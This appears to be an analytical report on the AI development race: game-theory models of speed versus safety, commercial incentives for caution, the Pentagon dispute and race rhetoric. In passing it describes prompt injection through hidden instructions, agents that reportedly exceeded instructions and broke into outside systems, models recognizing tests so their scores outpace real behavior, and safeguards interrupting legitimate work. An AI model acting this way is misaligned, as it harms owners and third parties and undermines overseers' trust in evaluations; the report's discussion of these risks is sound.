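*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every AI company more resources lowers the risk of disaster only when there are few companies. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry toward speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and when the number of firms is above a critical level, it also raises the risk of disaster.

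A simpler model gives the same pattern. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a share s of them on speed and the rest on safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of Rs, so doubling its spending on speed halves the expected wait. When a firm's AGI arrives, it causes a disaster with probability s, so a firm that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause one. If the winner's AGI is safe, the winner gains V and the others gain nothing. If it causes a disaster, every firm loses D.

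If the rivals all spend a share t on speed, a firm's expected payoff is

R × [s(V − s(V + D)) − (N − 1)t²D] / [1 + Rs + (N − 1)Rt].

The first term in the numerator is what the firm expects from its own AGI, and the second is what it expects to lose from its rivals' disasters. The 1 in the denominator represents impatience, because firms care less about payoffs that come later. In equilibrium all the firms choose the same share, and none gains by changing it, when

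V − 2s(V + D) + Rs[(N − 1)(1 − s)V − Ns(V + D)] = 0.

If resources are very scarce, only the part before the R matters, and s = V / [2(V + D)] however many firms there are. AGI is then so far away that a firm hardly needs to think about its rivals, and it hurries only because it would like the prize sooner.

If resources are plentiful, only the square brackets matter, and

s = (N − 1)V / [(N − 1)V + N(V + D)].

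AGI is now close, so impatience hardly counts and the firm hurries only to beat its rivals. With one rival, that is a weaker reason than impatience was, and extra money makes both firms more careful. With five rivals it is a stronger one, because someone else will probably get there first and might cause a disaster anyway. The two shares are equal when

N = 2 + V/D,

which is the critical number in this version. The table sets V equal to D, so the critical number is three. The last column gives what each firm can expect, as a fraction of V, when somebody reaches AGI.

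| Firms | Risk of disaster when R = 1 | Risk of disaster when R = 10 | Value of AGI to each firm when R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 27% | 29% | −0.17 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | −0.24 |

The last column changes sign at the same number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that above the critical number, firms race toward something they expect to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same thing happens in the "suicide region" of Tan's model. This could explain why executives who warn about AI and ask for regulation still spend billions to build it.

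Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms also raises the risk, from 21% when two firms have 10 units each to 30% when ten firms have 2 units each.

Polborn's earlier model, in which adding rivals can make everyone more careful, seems to contradict this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that the effect of new rivals depends on how much danger each one adds. If the industry's total danger stays the same as companies join, each company counts a smaller share of it as its own and races harder. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race follows the same formula as in Polborn's earlier model, so it weakens as more companies join beyond a certain number.

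### What extra money would do today

Six companies were within half a year of the frontier in September. If all six count as rivals, the industry is above the critical number in the simpler model unless the prize is more than four times the loss from a disaster. With a smaller prize, another $80 billion for every developer would make the race slightly more dangerous. If only the leading two count, extra money would make them safer whatever the size of the prize.

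Money has a modest effect in either case. In the table, multiplying resources by ten changes the risk by three percentage points or less, while going from two firms to six at R = 10 raises it by about eight points.

The simpler model also assumes that risk depends on the share of its resources a company spends on safety. That makes sense if more powerful systems need proportionally more safety work. But if a fixed set of tests would catch most problems, a richer company could run all of them with a smaller share of its budget, and extra money would be more likely to reduce risk.

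These results complicate proposals to limit computing power. Dziuda and her colleagues think extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, so a tax on chips could backfire unless there were many rivals. She favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model is also somewhat encouraging for a company that wants to spend its reserves on caution. If it can convince its rivals that it has committed to a slower, safer pace, they have less reason to hurry and should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect.

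## Does safety win customers and staff?

A company that can afford to be cautious has more reason to do so if caution also attracts customers and staff. In the two-company game at the start of this report, each company gains 3 points if both test and 1 if both skip testing. If only one skips, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. But if customers and researchers worth b points leave the company that skips for the one that tests, the company that tests gains b instead of 0, and the other gains 4 − b instead of 4.

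If its rival tests, a company does better by testing when 3 is more than 4 − b. If its rival skips testing, the company does better by testing when b is more than 1. Both conditions hold when b is above 1, so each company tests whatever the other does. This is a race to the top, in which rivals copy one another's better safety practices to win customers, staff or public trust. If b is below 1, the companies are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Safety therefore has to attract enough business and staff to outweigh the delay. The reward also shrinks when people can't tell who tested. If b would be 2 but only 40% of customers and researchers can see the difference, the reward falls to 0.8 and both companies skip testing.

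### Recruits who explain their choice

In his November essay, Amodei describes how he thinks Anthropic gets its rivals to act more responsibly. Many of the thousands of candidates it has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. Whenever one accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He occasionally sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

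This account comes from Amodei, who runs the company it makes look good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives its rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. That mistake would usually make the rivals safer, so the worry is only a weak objection to the result. But the effect could fade if a rival worked out that candidates had really left for the pay.

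Some researchers change companies over safety. Amodei and other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety. He now leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

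These moves don't necessarily make the company that loses people safer. Amodei's mechanism works if OpenAI wants people like Leike enough to change its practices. If it instead hires people who care less about safety, it ends up with fewer employees who would object to a rushed release.

A good reputation may not keep recruits either. The State of AI covers the resignation of a researcher named Coxon, who had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

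The benefit of attracting and keeping researchers can probably justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones. If a company loses five researchers a year because it lacks some safety practice, and each is worth $20 million to it, it would gain by spending up to $100 million a year on the practice. But a quarter without new models would have cost Anthropic at least $2.7 billion in profit, by the estimate in the previous section. The delay would have had to attract or keep at least 135 such researchers to make up for that.

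Amodei also concedes a tension in his strategy, because a company sets a stronger example when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company's example still has some influence when it isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. If a company could persuade its rivals to cut their risk by 8% from second place and by 10% from first, leading would gain only two more points, which would have to justify the extra speed. Mowshowitz doubts that they would, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what superintelligence requires.

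### What has spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published a framework that tied stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its own in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a government summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta published its own in February 2025. California made such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers in January 2026.

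Embedded evaluators have spread faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in the fall of 2026, and OpenAI had signed its own agreements with assessors by mid-November.

Both practices fit the theory of a race to the top, but governments also pressed for them. Companies made the Seoul promise to ministers, and six companies agreed to hire auditors because the White House asked them to. No public evidence shows how much recruits or customers influenced either practice.

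Evaluators also got less access as the idea spread. Anthropic gives them continuing access, OpenAI mostly gives them access for defined projects, and the companies that have gone no further than the White House Accord use a hired auditor. A rival that wants credit for a practice can copy only the part people notice, or adopt a strict framework and weaken it later.

Everything on this list is cheap for a large developer. A few people can write a framework in some months, and employing a handful of evaluators costs almost nothing. There is no case of one developer holding back a finished model for three months and its rivals copying the delay to keep their staff.

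### Rinehart's argument

Competition might improve safety even if no customer or recruit cared about it. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) uses "race to the bottom" to describe rising standards. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that warned against handing an advantage to China.

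A company that pays for a coding agent wants it to follow instructions, report failures honestly and leave unrelated files alone. A developer that trains its model to behave this way should get both a better product and a better-aligned model from the same work.

Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that audits other models. It holds realistic conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and help with misuse, and a separate model then scores the results. Leike calls this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning developers can try changes and keep whatever improves the score. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

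xAI was the exception, which is awkward for the argument because xAI faced the same competition as the others. Competition may help a company that already wants to improve, but it didn't force xAI to. The falling scores don't show that competition was the cause, either, since they would also have fallen if researchers had simply invented a useful tool.

A score that developers train toward can also improve faster than the behavior it is supposed to measure, especially now that models often recognize tests. Rinehart published his essay in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Those agents exceeded their instructions, the kind of failure that better alignment should prevent, but customers weren't using them.

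Rinehart says there is no guarantee that the trend will continue after the next large jump in capability. He relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies learn what is safe mostly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. This is a good description of how products improve, but trial and error only works if people survive their mistakes and notice them.

### What buyers pay for

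Surveys show that buyers will pay for some kinds of safety. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how they handled conversations. The table shows what users would pay for each feature and how often they gave it as the main reason for a choice.

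| Feature | Worth per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

For highly sensitive tasks, users put a value of $15.24 on keeping people from reading their conversations. But the payment was hypothetical, and people offer more when they don't have to pay. Over 80% of the users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a more private plan.

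*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who liked personalized AI tended to bid too much. However, the label removed all doubt, which real labels seldom do, and no developer can guarantee that its next model won't cause a disaster.

Business buyers have similar priorities. In a Futurum survey, 52% chose a seller's expertise as a criterion, 51% chose data handling and privacy, and 45% chose price. *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Gartner, advises technology companies that good guardrails speed up sales by removing buyers' worries. Yet the chief executives of those companies ranked security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities, so either they are missing an opportunity or their customers push harder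 for other things.

Buyers also care about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported savings from AI of less than 10%. Many buyers couldn't compare safety even if they wanted to. In a survey covered by Fortune (2026), the main obstacle for one respondent in three was too little capacity for studying and trying out new tools.

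Anthropic has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index and took in $7 billion more than OpenAI in the third quarter. It also makes a very good coding model, which seems to attract more of its customers than its reputation for safety does. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall and for 33% of coding tasks, whereas a reputation for safety would presumably help with all kinds of tasks.

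Users' trust in Claude follows a similar pattern. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. But 76% of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. The equivalent figures for people who had only heard of ChatGPT or Gemini were higher, at 54% and 60%. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

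### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes tested what a company gains and loses by setting limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from a court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, keeping only two bans, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop them. On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

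Consumers took Anthropic's side. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that on February 28, just after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often as the day before, while downloads of Claude rose 51%. More than a million people then signed up for Claude each day for most of a week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

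Businesses were more nervous, partly because the supply-chain label meant defense contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's lawyer told a judge that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*). LLMBase reports that one financial customer paused a $15 million contract and two deals worth a combined $80 million now needed clauses letting the customer cancel. Anthropic's head of public sector sales expected to lose over $150 million a year in defense contracts (Domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*).

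Anthropic had a reason to make the damage sound large, since it was asking the court for urgent help. But even $150 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. If five million people signed up for Claude that week, about one in eight would have to pay $20 a month for a year to replace that amount. The company's total revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the blacklisting, though probably not because of the refusal.

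The legal risk remains. Federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted to make an example of Anthropic, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

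Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

So far, a popular company with a strong product has been able to refuse a powerful customer with only modest losses. A weaker developer might not have managed this. The public also knew what it was rewarding, because a ban on mass surveillance is easy to understand from a headline. Developers don't get a similar surge in downloads when they quietly spend another month testing whether a model deceives people.

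### Why customers don't pay to prevent a disaster

Suppose a disaster would cost each of a million companies $1 million, and a developer could spend $100 million to lower the disaster's probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $1,000 to each company, or $1 billion in total. If 200,000 of those companies are the developer's customers, it could cover the cost by charging each of them an extra $500, half of what the precaution is worth to them.

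But a customer that switches to a cheaper rival saves the $500 and still gets the protection, as long as the developer keeps taking the precaution. Every customer can reason this way, and if enough leave, the developer can't pay for the precaution. Economists call this free riding. It happens even if every buyer knows exactly how much safer the precaution makes the world, so better information alone won't solve it.

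By contrast, protection against hijacking gives customers a reason to keep paying a developer with good defenses. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them may obey and send out its owner's files. A customer that leaves the developer loses its defenses against this.

Much of the work that customers pay for also makes disasters less likely. If an agent ignores hidden instructions, a criminal can't easily turn thousands of copies of it against a hospital. An agent that stays within its task is less likely to break into another company's servers. Rinehart's argument holds up well for dangers like these, which show up in ordinary use as small, frequent failures.

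Customers put little pressure on developers to fix flaws that rarely cause harm. If a flaw makes an agent do something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, a customer that runs 1,000 tasks a year would encounter such a failure once in 10,000 years on average, so it has no reason to switch. But if the developer's agents perform 10 billion tasks a year across all customers, the flaw would cause about 1,000 disasters a year.

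### When customers want less safety

Sometimes the better product is the more dangerous one. An obedient model is as useful to a criminal as to an honest customer, so a developer that wants to prevent misuse has to make its model disobey some people. Such a model annoys honest customers whose questions look suspicious.

Developers compete to make their safeguards less annoying to customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compares how the two companies presented new models at the start of September. Anthropic, which has the better safety grade, advertised 85% fewer interventions by its safeguards on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it.

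Anthropic's percentages don't show whether it made its filter better or only looser. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, and ten of those come from somebody planning an attack. A strict filter stops nine of the ten and also interrupts 10,000 honest users. If the developer loosens the filter until it interrupts only 1,500, it might stop just six of the ten. A better filter could also interrupt only 1,500 and still stop nine. Customers would be equally happy with either one, because they would notice the 8,500 fewer interruptions but not the three extra dangerous answers.

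Privacy creates a similar conflict. The users Zou surveyed most valued keeping people from reading their conversations, but reading suspicious conversations is one way for a developer to catch someone planning violence or building a weapon. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems that may have hurt Anthropic's sales in the third quarter. A developer that deletes all conversations immediately would please customers who object to retention, but would lose the records it needs to investigate misuse. Automated monitoring may ease the conflict, though a person still has to review the conversations it flags. Users in the survey objected much less to a model learning from their conversations than to a person reading them.

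## Can talk of a race create one?

How careful a company is willing to be depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and speeches, essays and advertisements can change that expectation. If everyone says that AI companies are racing, a company that would rather be careful may decide that it would fall behind if it were. It speeds up, its rivals notice and do the same, and the companies end up in the race that people described. People who already wanted fewer rules or faster releases can also cite the race as their reason, whether or not they believe in it.

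### When beliefs decide the outcome

Suppose two companies each choose between taking care and racing. Each gets 4 if both take care and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. If one company thinks the other will take care with probability p, taking care is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Taking care is better when p is above two-thirds.

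This is an assurance game. If the reward for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is always more than the 4p from being careful, so the companies race whatever they believe about each other.

| Chance that the rival takes care | Value of taking care | Value of racing in the assurance game | Value of racing in the prisoner's dilemma |
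|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

In the assurance game, a company will race if a speech lowers its confidence in its rival's restraint from 80% to 60%. Once the rival sees this, it races too, and both get 2 instead of 4. Each can then truthfully say that the other is racing, even if the speech was false at the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same speech changes nothing because both companies were going to race anyway.

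A company can act on the speech without believing it. If it sees a 40% chance that its rival will take the speech seriously and race, it can be only 60% confident that the rival will take care. Talk can also make losing to a particular rival seem worse. If a company comes to value being left behind at −4 instead of 0, it needs to be 86% confident that its rival will take care before it does the same.

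Neither company gains by convincing the other that it will race, because the other then races too and the first gets 2 when it could have had 3 or 4. So when executives talk about winning a race, they are probably addressing someone else, such as investors who want growth or a government that might regulate them, but their rivals hear it too. Reassuring talk is also less believable than alarming talk. Even a company that plans to race does better if its rival is careful (3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise care.

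### Which game are AI companies playing?

Many companies are building AI quickly, but that doesn't settle whether the industry is in a race, because they could be hurrying against their own interest. A post on the AI Impacts blog gives the analogy of people playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They can play as much chess as they like, but it's the wrong strategy for anyone who wants a prize.

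Much depends on how far the danger falls on the companies themselves, because fear of a shared disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game. Suppose that whenever either company races, there is a risk of a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by 2 on average. Each company still gets 4 if both take care, but a company now gets 3 if it races alone, 0 if both race and −2 if it alone takes care. If p is the chance that the other company takes care, taking care is worth 6p − 2 on average and racing is worth 3p, so taking care is better when p is above two-thirds.

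Frontier developers therefore probably face both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. If a month of testing mainly protects strangers from hackers, a company loses little by skipping it, so the choice is close to a prisoner's dilemma. But letting AI systems build their successors with little supervision could destroy the company and kill the people who run it, so that choice is closer to an assurance game. In an assurance game, a company's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, so talk of a race could do the most harm where the stakes are highest. Beliefs about rivals also decide the outcome in Choi and colleagues' model when fear of missing out drives companies, and at the intermediate levels of danger where Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are both stable.

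All this assumes that executives take the danger seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". That fits an assurance game. But the same article describes executives who see a race that they can't safely slow on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Executives would say this in either game, because each company prefers mutual care to mutual racing in both. We would learn more from knowing what OpenAI or Anthropic would do if it were certain that all the others had stopped.

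### The missile gap

Researchers worried about the language of an AI race well before ChatGPT. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to encourage cooperation by describing the rush to develop AI differently. They thought the race was at least partly real, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

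One Cold War arms race began with a mistake. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear policy, recalling that they thought they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. But the Soviets had decided against a rapid build-up, and by late 1961 American satellite photographs showed only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

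The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, which turned a race that Americans had mostly imagined into a real one. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

The mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the build-up continued after the photographs had disproved it. By then the missile gap had already helped justify the build-up, and the air force and its supporters in Congress had their own reasons to want missiles. The Soviets also had other reasons, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. A false belief about an AI rival could last longer, because American planners could count missiles from space but nobody can photograph how carefully a Chinese company trains its models.

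The Bulletin article recommends gathering a great deal of intelligence about what the other side can do and intends to do, and assessing it soberly, before deciding to sprint for a new weapon. It doesn't conclude that every such sprint is a mistake.

### Who says there is a race?

Some of the leading AI companies were founded on the idea that a careful developer must build powerful AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Anthropic's founders later made a similar bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

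Altman's argument depended on a low opinion of Google, and Anthropic's on a low opinion of developers that cared less about safety. More recently, both have applied the argument to China. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Altman and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

Politicians talk about a race more bluntly. President Trump declared in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to build AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. The White House's 2025 AI action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and compares the contest to the space race. Lawfare points out that this comparison suggests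 there is a finish line.

Technology companies and investors often invoke a race when they argue for or against a policy. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. OpenAI has cited the race when arguing against rules on the use of copyrighted material, though those rules have very little to do with national security.

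*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the use of national security to justify light rules "Regulation Sacrifice". One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025, when announcing a hearing, that the United States should beat China by outracing it in innovation, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

When people use it as a justification, talk of a race can do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Congress is considering a liability law that would cut the reward for racing against a careful rival from 5 to 3, so that the companies could settle on care. If senators reject the law because they think America must win a race, the reward stays at 5 and the companies keep racing, whatever the companies themselves believe.

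### Zarkesh's letter

One of the most detailed accounts of how this reasoning works inside a company is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), an open letter dated November 26 and updated on December 1. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He writes that he left about three months before the letter, partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

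He thinks his former colleagues are altruistic, and that this is part of the problem. If they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In his account, the company at first wasn't sure it should work on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

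Zarkesh's most original point is that this strategy gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its rivals. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster if it wins and a 30% chance if a rival does. Pushing the frontier raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50%, but also hurries everyone and adds three percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. The total risk then falls from 24% to 23%, so pushing seems right. But if Anthropic decides that the rival's risk is only 20%, pushing raises the total from 17% to 18%. A kinder view of OpenAI would therefore mean that Anthropic had been making the world more dangerous, which people who joined to do good would find hard to accept.

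He also argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish" opinions of its competitors and of China have made cooperation harder. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's good example will have little influence on other companies without trust between them. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly, according to Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026).

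Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, Faisal writes, citing Business Insider. The company had addressed the general charge in September, around the time Coxon resigned. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports the company's answer, which was that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. Zarkesh himself credits the company with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

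Some of Anthropic's recent behavior also counts against his account. He praises OpenAI for publishing its pretraining losses on November 22 with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, calling this "a true olive branch". Anthropic published its own loss curves on December 4. That doesn't prove that Anthropic trusts OpenAI, but a company unable to trust its rivals at all probably wouldn't have followed within two weeks. Amodei has also argued publicly for coordinating with China on safety.

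The letter is one person's view, and it includes no internal documents showing that a low opinion of OpenAI changed a particular decision. But the incentive it describes would exist even if everyone at Anthropic were honest, and it would affect any company that justifies its speed by pointing to its rivals' carelessness. Zarkesh also notes that OpenAI may have published its losses because it expects to benefit from rules based on them.

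### People and language models in the same game

There is some experimental evidence on how rivals influence each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. They played at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

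The winner then risked losing everything it had earned. This risk rose with the share of its choices that had been Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table shows what each player can expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length, if both stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Safe is better if the rival is |
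|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | (never better) |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | more than 68% likely to be Safe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | more than 3% likely to be Safe |

At a maximum risk of 60%, this is an assurance game with almost the same threshold as the one at the start of this section. At 90%, players should need hardly any trust. Yet people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% when the maximum was 10%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held up.

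People may have had good reason to choose Unsafe. They could change their choice between rounds, and someone who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who was always Safe would win by half a step at little risk.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

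The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead slightly raised the odds. The experiment is thin evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind, though the idea is plausible.

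In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. The models also differed in how they chose. A rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for humans, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and Safe when it was high, which is closer to the best strategy under the game's payoffs than the humans came.

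Wording alone could substantially change the models' behavior. When the researchers described a company's executive as fond of risk instead of averse to it, Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also presented the same game to one small model as eight different stories, and its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. But that model often failed to work out who was ahead or what each player had earned, so it may have been reacting to the wording without understanding the game.

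The researchers also wrote some instructions saying that rival companies do better through mutual restraint, and others saying that they can gain only at each other's expense. These instructions would have been the closest test of race rhetoric in either study, but the paper reports no results for them.

The human experiment didn't test rhetoric either. Every participant read the same instructions about competing for "technological supremacy", so the experiment can't show whether gentler language would have made them more careful. After every round, they also saw exactly what their rival had chosen, which AI companies can't do, and their Unsafe choices harmed no outsiders. Still, the experiment suggests that people at real companies who see a rival take risks may do the same, even when the danger to themselves hardly changes their behavior. If being told that a rival is taking risks has the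 same effect, talk could start the process. Researchers could test that cheaply by giving participants in half the pairs a false report about their rival.

### Isn't the race real anyway?

One objection is that people talk about a race because there is one, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would be competing just as hard if nobody had ever used the word. On this view, softer language would only make the problem harder to discuss.

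This objection is mostly right about the American companies. Their rivalry has obvious commercial causes, and Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's motives explains at most how its staff came to terms with it. The objection is weaker for China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race to AGI is among mainly American companies. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

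"Fiction" now seems too strong, given Alibaba's superintelligence plan and how close several Chinese companies are to the frontier. But this doesn't show that the talk was harmless. If American speeches and chip controls helped persuade Chinese leaders that they were in a race, the speeches would look accurate today because they helped create the race they described, just as talk of a missile gap would have looked accurate in 1970. We would need to know what Chinese officials believed before the talk began, and what changed their minds, to tell whether it caused the race or only described it. There is little public evidence of either.

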